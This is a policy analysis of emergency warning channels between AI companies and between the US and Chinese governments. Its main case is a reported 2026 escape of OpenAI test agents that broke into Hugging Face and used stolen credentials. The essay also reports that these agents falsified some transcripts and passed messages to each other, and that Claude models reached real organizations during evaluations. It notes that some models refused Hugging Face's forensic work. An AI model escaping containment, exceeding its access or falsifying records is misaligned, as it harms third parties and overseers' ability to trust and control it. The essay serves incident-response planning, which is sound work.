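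A leak in March 2026 shows how quickly copies spread. Anthropic accidentally released the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. The leak contained about 500,000 lines of ordinary software in nearly 2,000 files, but no weights. People copied it across the code-hosting site GitHub within hours, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026). When Anthropic sent copyright notices, one programmer responded by using AI tools to rewrite the program in other languages so that it could stay online, and the new version became popular too, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedown Requests To Remove 8,000+ Copies of Claude Code* (2026).

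Searching for copies of a model's weights has a similar weakness. Changing a single number in the file produces a different hash, so a search for the original hash would miss any copy that someone had retrained or compressed. Hosting companies also can't find copies kept on machines with no internet connection.

However, weights are much larger than source code, so a warning has more time to work. Closed developers don't usually publish the size of their models, but as a rough guide, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 takes up 1.4 terabytes, according to Forkast. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, a full copy takes a little over three hours. If every holder kept passing on copies at that speed, one at a time, a single copy would become 128 within a day. *Kimi K3’s Open Weights Are Live. The Proliferation Debate Just Got Concrete* (Park, 2026) reports 2,850 downloads in the first hour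 after Moonshot published the model. Many of these were probably still incomplete when the hour ended, because a full copy within that time would have needed about three gigabits per second. If the file had been stolen, taking it offline after 40 minutes would have interrupted many of the downloads, while taking it offline the next morning would have achieved much less.

A later warning could still help in other ways. Download records would help investigators find some of the people who had copies. Anthropic could replace any passwords or keys that the thief took along with the weights. Cloud companies could refuse to run the model. Holding a file the size of Kimi K3 takes at least 18 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, so most people would have to rent the hardware, although a compressed version would need less. These steps would reduce the number of people using the stolen model, but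 would be unlikely to stop a government or a well-funded criminal group.

### Flaws, and criminals who use several models

If an Alibaba engineer found a phrase that made Claude reveal other customers' data, she would also know the model version and how often the phrase worked. Anthropic could block the phrase for every customer, but Alibaba could fix the same flaw in Qwen only on its own servers.

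An urgent call about a flaw in a competitor's model makes sense only if somebody is already exploiting it or the attack has started circulating online, because the call would reveal a working attack and something about how the caller tests competitors' models. The caller should check its own models first, because the same attack may work on them.

China's national vulnerability database announced what it described as a backdoor, a hidden way into a system, in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba then banned its staff from using the product. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security research center at Tsinghua University in Beijing, treats the episode as part of a cycle of distrust between the two countries. Alibaba could have used an emergency contact to ask Anthropic whether the alleged backdoor was a deliberate feature,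 a mistake or a misunderstanding. It might not have believed the answer, but its engineers would have had something specific to check.

Xiao says the two governments should communicate about subjects including flaws in AI systems, unexpected behavior by frontier models, and major AI-enabled cyber events. That list suits a government channel, which officials can also use for routine notices, better than it suits an emergency number.

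Criminals already use models from both countries in the same attack. Between January 11 and February 18, 2026, a Russian-speaking attacker broke into more than 600 firewalls (devices that control traffic into a network) in over 55 countries. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* describes someone with limited skills who used at least two commercial AI services, one to write tools and plan attacks and another for extra help moving through a network after breaking in. CyberInsider's *Hacker used AI to breach 600 FortiGate appliances across 55 countries* names DeepSeek and Claude as models used in what appears to be the same campaign.

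Each developer sees only its own part of such a campaign. In 2025 OpenAI banned a group of Chinese-language accounts that had used ChatGPT for help with phishing and malware and had asked it about automating more of the work with DeepSeek, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) quotes Ben Nimmo, who leads such investigations at OpenAI, as saying that investigators get "just a glimpse" of how attackers use a particular model. If only one company closes an attacker's accounts, the attacker can carry on with the other company's model.

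In the firewall campaign, Anthropic could have given DeepSeek the attacker's internet addresses and the times of the activity. DeepSeek could then have looked for matching accounts on its own service. A weekly exchange would have been fast enough for much of this information, because the campaign lasted more than five weeks. But AWS found that the attacker once gave an AI service a full map of a victim's internal network, with working passwords, and asked how to break into more machines. A developer that notices such a request should first warn the victim, then call the other developer if it has reason to think that the attacker is using both models.

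The message would reveal customer information and some of the caller's detection methods. AWS warns that lists of known malicious addresses and tools are of limited use against this attacker, who relied on programs that legitimate security testers also use. Account details and exact times would help DeepSeek more than a list of the attacker's software.

### A suspected state attack

An American company that suspects a Chinese state attack should normally call the US government rather than a Chinese company, and a Chinese company in the reverse position would call its own government. For example, Anthropic might see an intruder coming from servers in China and suspect the Chinese government because of the addresses, the methods and perhaps a similarity to earlier attacks. If the servers were Tencent's, Tencent could disconnect them. But attribution, working out who caused an event, is slow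 and often uncertain, so Tencent could not settle the question on the phone. The call could also reveal what Anthropic had noticed, and Tencent might pass that to the Chinese government.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a less urgent case, involving two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. OpenAI banned the accounts and published its findings without involving a Chinese company, as far as the report shows. It could close the accounts itself, and no Chinese developer needed to act that day.

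A company that causes an accident still has a strong reason to call if the other side might suspect a state. A runaway OpenAI agent inside Alibaba's network could look much like an American intelligence operation. Xiao warns that governments may have little time to tell a technical failure from a deliberate attack, and that one side may retaliate for an accident. OpenAI would know the agent was its own, and could tell Alibaba when the agent escaped and what it had been trying to do. Alibaba could compare this with its logs. Chinese officials might still suspect a cover story, so OpenAI should tell the US government as well.

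### False alarms

Even a good screening process would produce many mistaken calls, because real emergencies are rare and suspicious signals are common. No public figures seem to exist for AI developers, so the following numbers are purely illustrative. Suppose that an American developer's monitors produce 1,000 signals a year that seem to involve a Chinese company, and that 10 of them are real emergencies. The staff recognize 90 percent of the real emergencies and wrongly treat 5 percent of the harmless signals as emergencies. They would make 9 justified calls and about 50 mistaken ones:

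$$\frac{990 \times 0.05}{(10 \times 0.90) + (990 \times 0.05)} \approx 85\%$$

About 85 percent of the calls would be mistaken, even though the staff judged 95 percent of the harmless signals correctly. That is nearly one mistaken call a week. The share depends heavily on how common real emergencies are. If 100 of the 1,000 signals were real, only a third of the calls would be mistaken. If only one were real, 98 percent would be.

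The developer could reduce this by requiring a second signal from a different source before calling, such as the cloud provider's records as well as its own monitor. If the second check had the same error rates as the first but made its mistakes independently, the staff would make about eight justified calls and two or three mistaken ones. Real checks often make the same mistakes, so the improvement would probably be smaller. Waiting for a second signal also takes time, and in this example the staff would miss about two real emergencies a year instead of one. Staff can also dismiss a warning that matters. According to OpenAI, its on-call team investigated an alert about a cybersecurity test in June 2026 and advised that the test did not have to be stopped. Two weeks later, agents in such tests broke into Hugging Face.

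A high share of mistaken calls may be acceptable if each one does little harm. With 50 mistaken calls for every 9 justified ones, the arrangement is still worthwhile if a justified call prevents more than about 5.6 times the damage that a mistaken one causes. Checking logs at a caller's request might take an Alibaba engineer an hour, but disconnecting a customer's servers could stop a hospital or a bank from working. If Alibaba disconnected them over a false alarm, it would also be slower to respond the next time.

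After the Claude Code leak, Anthropic sent GitHub an overbroad takedown request. GitHub at first reported acting on notices against a network of about 8,100 code repositories. Anthropic then cut the request to one repository and 96 copies, according to APH Networks' *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak*. A developer with one weak signal should therefore ask the other company to check its logs, and ask for a shutdown only when it has stronger evidence.

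## How company-to-company warning worked in the July 2026 OpenAI incident

The break-in at Hugging Face is the best-documented case of an accident at one AI company affecting another company. OpenAI and Hugging Face both published accounts that show fairly well who knew what each day and when the companies told each other. There is no sign that they had designated emergency contacts for each other. But both are based in the United States, and OpenAI was a customer of Hugging Face, so they could talk more easily than an American and a Chinese company could.

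### What each company knew, day by day

OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never intended to release, could carry out cyberattacks. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents running on these models reached the public internet just after midnight, Universal Time, on Wednesday, July 8. At 04:38 on Saturday, July 11, they took the first confidential data from Hugging Face's servers without anyone at OpenAI knowing.

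Hugging Face's monitoring tools raised several alerts during the attack, but staff did not give them enough priority or connect them in time, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary of the company's own report. The last recorded action came on the afternoon of Monday, July 13, after the security team had cut off network access. It is unclear when the team first understood what was happening. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* relays a newspaper account in which Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, which would put the detection on Saturday, July 11. In its own statement, published on Thursday, July 16, Hugging Face dated the detection to "earlier this week." The company also wrote that it had since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches somebody within minutes on any day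 of the week, which suggests that the weekend had delayed its response.

In that statement Hugging Face told the public about the break-in and said that it had informed law enforcement. It did not know which model the attacker had used, or even whether the model was a hosted one or a downloaded copy. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the intruder had reached its data. (Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, puts this contact on July 16, based on a talk that OpenAI gave in August.)

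At 12:03 on Sunday, July 19, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its own research systems. Staff traced it to the cyberattack tests and began stopping them that evening, but did not yet suspect that Hugging Face was involved. On July 20 they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service, and they asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already canceled two of them while responding to a break-in on its own systems, and that its investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account. The two companies had been investigating the same event, and OpenAI announced this on July 21.

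Most of this sequence rests on the companies' own accounts. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, sent three people to OpenAI for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 700 agents joined the attack. The review did not cover OpenAI's investigation process, and the reviewers did not check OpenAI's report, so they could not confirm when OpenAI's staff first suspected their own models. They found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated, always on a small scale. Two companies comparing records in an emergency would have to consider that agents might have altered some of them.

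### Signals in May and June

OpenAI had reasons to call Hugging Face nearly two months earlier. On May 26, agents in an unrelated training run found six access keys that Hugging Face users had left exposed online, and used some of them to create projects on the site. Around the same time, an OpenAI team noticed that some agents were getting onto the internet without permission. In September, outside researchers told Reuters that OpenAI agents had hijacked user accounts and probed Hugging Face for weaknesses as early as May, according to CNA's *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026). OpenAI says it has no evidence connecting the May 26 activity to the July break-in.

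A message listing the six keys would have let Hugging Face cancel them and perhaps watch more closely for automated accounts. However, OpenAI may not have worked out what happened to the keys until after July. The team that noticed the unauthorized internet access knew less than the later report contains and may not have known that another company was involved.

The on-call team missed a second opportunity on June 27, when it decided to let the tests continue. On July 5, after an outage, OpenAI's responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal software server. The responders took the server offline and, the next day, told JFrog, which makes the server's software, about the flaw the agents had used. The tests resumed on July 7. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet realize that the agents had been passing messages to each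 other, or what that meant.

OpenAI warned JFrog within about a day because software companies have a familiar routine for reporting flaws to each other. OpenAI had no equally clear routine for agents that misbehave, but it is now writing one, which also covers who decides whether to notify affected companies.

### Where the time went

About nine days passed between the first theft of data from Hugging Face and the conversation in which the two companies worked out what had happened.

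| Stage | What had to happen | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | OpenAI notices that its agents are misbehaving | 8 days and 7 hours |
| Attribution | Someone connects those agents with the break-in | Between 12 and 36 hours |
| Contact | OpenAI reaches someone at Hugging Face who can answer | Some part of July 20 |

Attribution has a range because OpenAI gives the date of the decisive exchange but not the hour. Detection took between 85 and 94 percent of the total time. Contact overlapped with attribution, because OpenAI called about some credentials and learned from the answer that its models were responsible. A special phone number might have saved a few hours on July 20, but it could not have helped before July 19, because OpenAI did not yet know it had anything to report.

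OpenAI could have shortened the detection stage without outside help. It says the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the agents' behavior as unsafe, but it had not applied them to these tests. It now monitors its agents' written reasoning and tool use more closely, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

Hugging Face's delay had a different cause. It knew about the break-in by July 13 at the latest but then went a week without learning who was behind it. A victim in that position can't use a list of emergency numbers because it doesn't know which one to call.

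The July 17 exchange was probably the two companies' clearest missed chance to act together. They were already talking, but about OpenAI's data. If they had traded technical identifiers, as in the first message outlined earlier, OpenAI's staff might have recognized their own server's name three days sooner. That assumes Hugging Face had found the name by then, which neither company has said. An agreed message format might therefore have helped more than faster delivery.

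### Would Hugging Face have asked the leading developers?

This way of dividing the time arguably underrates standing contacts. If Hugging Face had been used to consulting a directory of emergency contacts, it might have sent its evidence to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few others by July 13, without knowing which of them was responsible. OpenAI could then have searched its systems for the identifiers and found a match within a day or so.

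This is plausible. Only a few companies train models capable of such an attack, so the list of recipients would have been short. Hugging Face was willing to tell the police, and a message with a few server and account names would have revealed little about its customers. OpenAI's staff had let tests continue after an internal alert, but their own server's name in a victim's records would have been much harder to dismiss.

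But the lack of a contact probably wasn't what held Hugging Face back. By July 16 it was already passing complaints to the developers whose models had refused to help with its investigation, so it had some way to reach them. There is no public sign that it asked them whether the attacker's agents were theirs. It also thought the attacker might be using a downloaded model, in which case no developer could have found the activity in its own records. And it had to analyze thousands of actions before it knew which identifiers were worth sending. Hugging Face would have needed an expectation that victims ask developers about an attack, and a promise from developers to check their records when asked.

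A message on July 13 would have come too late to protect Hugging Face, which had already stopped the attack, but it would have helped OpenAI, whose agents were still running. According to Axios, the agents read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems on July 19, which a warning six days earlier would probably have prevented. Other victims would also have learned of the attack sooner. In a July 28 update to its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the agents had used four accounts on four other services in connection with the attack, and that it was still notifying the services' owners.

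A message on the evening of Saturday, July 11, could have prevented much more. According to Hugging Face's count, as reported by noze, the agents took 3,892 actions on Sunday and 1,130 on Monday, together about 29 percent of the total. None of those actions would have happened if OpenAI had stopped the tests by midnight on Saturday. The agents also would not have downloaded Hugging Face's private source code, which they did early on Monday. But Hugging Face's staff would first have had to understand Saturday's alerts.

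### The Chinese model in the investigation

Hugging Face also needed help with its own investigation and wanted AI models to analyze the attacker's actions. The American models Opus and Fable, both from Anthropic, refused much of this work, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026).

Hugging Face's team switched to Z.ai's open-weight GLM 5.2 and ran a compressed version on its own machines. AI agents went through the log of the attack, rebuilt its sequence and listed the credentials the intruder had touched. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of days. GLM also helped decode data that the attacker had disguised. A simple search of the logs had found only a quarter of the stolen secrets. Because the model ran in-house, the team could analyze the attacker's data and the stolen credentials without sending them outside Hugging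 Face's systems.

By July 21, OpenAI had admitted Hugging Face to a program that gives approved defenders more access to its models' cybersecurity abilities, the kind of exception an emergency contact might have arranged. But Hugging Face had needed that access a week earlier, and it could use GLM without asking anyone. Hugging Face now advises other companies to prepare for attacks by choosing and testing a model they can run themselves. This is good advice for a company with enough computing power, but a smaller victim that can't run such a model would still depend on a developer answering its call.

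Z.ai had published the Chinese model's weights, and nothing in the accounts suggests that its staff played any part in the investigation. The choice of that model therefore does not show that American and Chinese companies cooperated.

### Anthropic finds three cases of its own

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search the records of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which began on July 23 and covered 141,006 test runs. By the next day, staff had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude models had got into the systems of real organizations. A misconfiguration had given the models internet access, although Anthropic had told them they had none.

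In the most serious incident, a model extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of an organization's live data. In another, Claude published a malicious software package that was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company that Claude had not known existed, and Claude used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. In the last incident, a research model broke into a company's application but stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

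Anthropic began notifying the three organizations on Monday, July 27, three days after identifying the incidents. The two it reached had noticed nothing, and on July 30 it was still trying to reach the third. Detection again took by far the most time, roughly three months for the earliest case. But making contact took longer than it had between OpenAI and Hugging Face. These organizations had no reason to expect a call from Anthropic, and a directory of AI developers would not have listed an ordinary company whose website a model had mistaken for part of a test.

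A public announcement can also prompt another company to act without a private warning. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's statement. A private warning on July 20 would have started the review at most three days earlier, which would have mattered little for incidents that were months old, but more if an agent had still been active.

### What governments were told

Hugging Face could not say who was responsible when it reported the attack to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It is less clear when OpenAI contacted the authorities. The FBI declined to comment when The National (2026) asked whether OpenAI had told federal authorities. An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models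 Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. By then the White House was monitoring the incident, Fox Business reported in *White House monitoring incident after OpenAI models escaped containment*.

OpenAI may not have had to report anything under state AI laws. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same way. The definition has four categories, three of which require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena think the incident arguably doesn't fit the fourth category, mainly because of the requirement about catastrophic risk.

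*The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by the think tank IAPS, suggests that Congress ask when and how OpenAI notified Hugging Face, and whether OpenAI had internal rules for doing so. OpenAI's report, published in August, includes the timing of the notification. The week the report came out, the Alabama attorney general's office subpoenaed OpenAI as part of an investigation into the incident.

None of the public accounts credits a government with connecting the two companies or identifying OpenAI. They did that themselves on July 20.

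### If the victim had been Chinese

Suppose the agents had instead broken into ModelScope, Alibaba's site in China for sharing AI models. OpenAI would have taken just as long to notice. Alibaba could have cut off the agents, as Hugging Face did, and used its own Qwen models to study the logs.

The customer call of July 17 would probably not have happened, since OpenAI is unlikely to have had an account there that it needed to protect. The call did not help identify the attacker, but it meant the companies had already been in touch when OpenAI found the credentials three days later.

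On July 20, OpenAI's staff would have found ModelScope credentials and had to decide whether to tell Alibaba, a Chinese competitor. They might well have consulted lawyers or the US government first. Then they would have had to find the right person at Alibaba and prove who they were, because a stranger who sends a security team its own stolen credentials could easily be mistaken for the thief. Designated contacts who had exchanged cryptographic keys beforehand could have verified each other's identities in minutes.

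Alibaba's reply might have been the hardest part to get. Hugging Face readily told OpenAI that an OpenAI server appeared in its evidence. An engineer at Alibaba might have needed permission to tell an American company the same thing during an open investigation, and might not have got it. In that case, OpenAI would have known that its agents had held ModelScope credentials, but not how much damage they had done with them. If getting a full answer had taken a week, contact would have added almost as much delay as detection did.

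If the attack had hit Alibaba instead of Hugging Face, some of the later cooperation would probably not have happened. OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's report on the attack and gave Hugging Face's security team wider access to its models. OpenAI restricts access to its products in China, so it could hardly have given Alibaba the same access.

Alibaba would also have had more reason than Hugging Face to suspect malice. On the day OpenAI admitted its role, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed there had been no malicious intent. Alibaba's staff could have found an American company's server name in their logs a week before that company called, and would presumably have told the Chinese authorities. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that if a foreign state had deliberately carried out the same intrusion against an American company,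 "we would likely call this a dangerous act of cyber-espionage," and that indictments or sanctions would eventually follow. Chinese officials could have reached the same conclusion before OpenAI offered any explanation.

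## Government crisis lines between Washington and Beijing

If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese company, officials in Beijing would want to hear from Washington whether the US government was involved. The two governments have had a hotline since 1998 and a military telephone link since 2008. In September 2026 they agreed to set up another line for AI incidents, but by mid-November neither had publicly said who would answer it. The older lines have a poor record, since China has several times left them unanswered in the crises when the United States most wanted to talk.

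### What Trump and Xi agreed

After President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China's foreign ministry announced that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said talks on a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, such as terrorists and criminals, would probably begin within four to eight weeks, according to Elmgren and Koh. Formal talks took about four months to arrange. On September 20, Bessent met He Lifeng, the Chinese vice premier who leads trade negotiations, in New York. Bessent then told reporters that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, as Sedensky reported in *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* (2026).

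China's state news agency said only that the two men had discussed issues "relating to AI." *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a day later Beijing had still not said whether it accepted the proposal, and that the two sides had kept chip export controls out of the discussion. Leaving them out probably helped, since the Chinese delegation had used the 2024 Geneva talks to ask for an end to those controls.

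Trump and Xi Jinping approved the idea later that week, during Xi's state visit to Washington. Each government published its own text, and ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

| Point | White House fact sheet | Chinese State Council, English text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super Intelligence (SI)" | "AI" |
| The dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its establishment |
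| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | Agreed to establish a "bilateral communication channel" | Agreed to establish a "bilateral communication channel" |

Most of the differences are small. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's commerce ministry said the New York meeting included the first AI dialogue, so the White House could reasonably describe the dialogue as already established. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, but the term could still cause confusion if an official later argued that an accident with an ordinary model was not an "SI incident."

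Both governments dropped Bessent's word "notification" and used "communication channel" instead (*goutong qudao* in the Chinese text that Xinhua published). A notification mechanism implies that each side will tell the other when something happens, but a communication channel does not commit either side to send anything. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) notes that the White House did not say what would count as an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that it was also unclear what kinds of notice each side would give. The agreement on incidents is one sentence long, with no deadline and no named office on either side.

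The two governments also want different things from AI diplomacy more generally, though they don't have to settle that disagreement to have a crisis line. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote after the summit that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance," Stan reported. On September 28, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that China was willing to keep talking to the United States through the AI dialogue but called for the United Nations to have a central role in governing the technology, according to Xinhua.

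### What has happened since the summit

On October 3, Bessent still described the notification process as something he planned to propose, and said he thought Beijing would agree, according to *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026). This is odd, because he had announced the proposal two weeks earlier and the leaders had since approved a channel. Most likely, the leaders had approved the idea and officials still had to write the procedure.

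In the same interview, on *The Axios Show*, Bessent said that the talks had covered uncontrolled AI agents and non-state actors who might use AI for cyberattacks or biological threats. He also mentioned an incident in which the Chinese model Kimi sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic, which he thought had helped convince Beijing of how powerful the technology was. In a case like that, Anthropic's staff could find and delete the data, and a message to the Treasury would only be a first step toward reaching them.

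On November 10, at a National Committee on U.S.-China Relations gala in New York, Bessent again said the governments planned a channel for rapid warnings about serious incidents. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026), he also said the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and maintain human oversight. A week later, EconoTimes pointed out that the public Chinese summary of the agreement included neither subject.

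Bessent described the line as a way for each government to warn the other about a serious incident involving its own models. Read literally, his description would cover an OpenAI agent that escaped into Chinese networks. It would not clearly cover an attack in the United States by a modified copy of Kimi, because the American government would know about the incident first but the model would be Chinese. The governments would have to decide whether the victim's government can start the conversation, or only the developer's government.

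As of November 17, the governments had not announced a date for the next exchange, which was due that month. The Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation leaders' meeting, about to start in Shenzhen, would have been a convenient occasion. No public report seems to show that the dialogue met in November or settled anything, though officials may have met privately. There is also no public sign that the incident channel is working.

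### Who would answer

Neither government has named a host for its end. In the United States, Bessent has led the effort, although the State Department would normally handle such an agreement. In China, the commerce ministry has described the AI dialogue as part of the countries' economic and trade consultations.

Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary from a Chinese business site, reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the hotline conceptual and that China's foreign ministry referred a question about it to an unnamed "competent authority." These details should be treated cautiously. The commentator concludes that China had accepted the dialogue but not yet the hotline. That was a fair reading of the ministry's reply, but the official Chinese text accepts a channel, at least in principle.

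Placing AI under the trade talks lets Bessent and He settle questions quickly, since they meet often and have direct access to their leaders. But trade talks are among the first things to suffer in a dispute. At the September summit the leaders extended their trade truce by only two months, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). If the truce collapsed, one side might suspend all the talks under the same framework, including those on AI.

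Neither the Treasury nor China's commerce ministry is an obvious place for engineers who can judge whether an AI agent is still spreading. The two departments could hire such engineers, or hand the channel to another agency once the negotiations end.

### Calls that went unanswered

Calls on the Beijing-Washington hotline went unanswered after two crises, according to Elmgren and Koh. The first was in May 1999, when American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, killing three Chinese journalists. Washington said the bombing was an accident. The second was in April 2001, when an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and China detained the American crew after they landed on the island.

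The Defense Telephone Link between the American and Chinese militaries requires 48 hours' notice to set up a call, which is far too slow to respond to an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

China left this link dormant when Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, and again in February 2023, when the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country. Beijing did not formally suspend the link either time, but it canceled several military dialogues in retaliation for Pelosi's visit. Elmgren and Koh say these cancellations made the link effectively unusable.

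*The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) describes a case in 2020 in which the link apparently helped calm a dangerous misunderstanding. American defense officials had learned that China's military feared a surprise attack in October, shortly before the US presidential election. General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reportedly used the link to reassure his Chinese counterpart, promising to call ahead if the United States were going to attack.

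Ruhl also warns that hotlines are hard to evaluate, because governments classify most crisis communications and nobody can observe how the same crisis would have gone without the line. The public record probably makes the lines look worse than they are, because officials may want to publicize unanswered calls but have good reason to keep helpful ones confidential. Even so, two of the failures came after deadly accidents, when a crisis line should be useful.

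### Why nobody picks up

Sometimes a government ignores a call to show that it is angry, which is how Elmgren and Koh interpret the disuse of the military link in 2022. Ignoring calls is an easy way to protest, especially if the other government is visibly eager to talk. It is also reversible, since officials can start answering again a month later without renegotiating anything.

Officials may also have nothing they are allowed to say. After the Belgrade bombing, China's leaders had to decide whether they believed it was an accident and what to demand from Washington. Anyone who answered before they decided would have heard an American explanation without knowing whether to accept it. Milley's call was easier to take because no attack had happened, so his counterpart could listen to a reassurance without giving up any claim against the United States.

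Some Chinese strategists object to crisis lines on principle. They argue that a line makes American patrols near China's coast less risky for the United States and so encourages more of them. A similar objection could apply to AI, since an American developer might run more dangerous tests if it expected to resolve any accident with a quick phone call. However, China's navy does not routinely patrol off California, whereas Chinese developers also test agents and would benefit from the same line.

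A runaway American AI agent in Chinese networks would look to Beijing rather like the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. An American system would have damaged China, and Washington would be calling to say the damage was unintentional. Chinese officials might again want to investigate before they talked. The AI channel would therefore be most useful in the kind of case where the older lines have the worst record.

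Written messages would partly solve this problem. Chinese engineers could use a short technical message like the one described earlier even if no Chinese official was ready to reply, and Beijing could accept the information without agreeing with the explanation. This works only if the message reaches someone who understands it and can pass it on, which depends more on staffing than on diplomacy.

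### Lines that stayed in use

News reports have compared the planned AI channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. The actual hotline between Washington and Moscow, which opened in 1963, carried typed messages, and operators tested it every hour. The governments set it up after the Cuban missile crisis showed how slow their communications were. Ruhl writes that Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, later recalled that his embassy sent telegrams to the Western Union office by messenger and could only hope that he did not stop on the way.

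American and Soviet leaders used their hotline during the Six-Day War of 1967 and after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. In 1971 the two governments agreed to tell each other about nuclear weapons accidents and certain planned missile launches. Ruhl proposes a similar US-China agreement on AI incidents, which could use either a new line or the existing ones. He would like it to include advance notice of major training runs and of new military systems that use AI. That would make the agreement much harder to negotiate, because training schedules are commercially sensitive and military deployment plans are secret.

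The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers are a better model for day-to-day work. Washington and Moscow opened them in 1988 to exchange standard notices about matters such as missile launches and arms inspections. Their staff send and receive messages even when nothing is wrong, so they notice if the equipment fails and know what a normal message looks like. In 2013 the two governments agreed to use the centers for cyber incidents as well, and in 2016 the Obama administration used that channel to warn Moscow about interference in the presidential election. The warning arrived, but it is hard to know whether it changed what Russia did.

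The nearest equivalent between the United States and China is a set of regular talks on safety at sea and in the air under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998. The talks did not prevent the Hainan collision three years later. China canceled them after Pelosi's trip to Taiwan, and they did not resume until April 2024.

Godek and Elmgren nevertheless take these talks as a model for a standing US-China dialogue on AI risks. They argue that Washington and Beijing can sustain such arrangements if the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides benefit. The long interruption after 2022 makes this sound too optimistic, though the talks did resume, which suggests that both militaries found them worth having. Regular talks can also survive a quarrel that would make a hotline useless, because missing a scheduled safety meeting does less harm than missing a call during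 an emergency.

Godek and Elmgren would give the AI dialogue four jobs:

- agreeing on definitions of risks and incidents;
- sharing routine information about risks, incidents and domestic rules;
- setting up procedures for notifying each other;
- reviewing incidents afterward.

If Beijing doubted that an escape had been accidental, a hotline could not resolve the doubt, but a joint review could help. Technical staff from both countries could examine the evidence weeks later, when there was less pressure to assign blame quickly. A convincing review would make the next warning easier to believe.

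### The IAPS design

Before the September agreement, Elmgren and Koh developed their own proposal at IAPS for a notification channel. They describe the proposal as provisional. They think the existing lines are too slow and too vulnerable to politics, and lack both people with AI expertise and agreed procedures for AI incidents.

The proposed channel would be run by civilian agencies, because military lines are especially easy to disrupt in a political dispute. It would carry technical facts about incidents, not intelligence or arguments about who was responsible. Notices would be voluntary. Staff would also use the channel regularly for non-emergency messages, so that both sides knew it worked. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) also call for regular contact in the title of *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*.

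Voluntary notice is probably the most the two governments would accept, but it leaves each free to stay silent about an embarrassing accident. Exchanging a short technical message every week would help a little, because each office would find it easier to send an urgent one and would notice if the other's messages stopped.

On the American side, Elmgren and Koh suggest that the State Department lead, with support from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The State Department already runs the American end of the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. CAISI is the government's main point of contact with frontier developers and has agreements to test models from major American companies before release. A diplomat directs the American nuclear center, with a senior military officer as deputy. An AI center could similarly have a director from the State Department and a deputy from CAISI.

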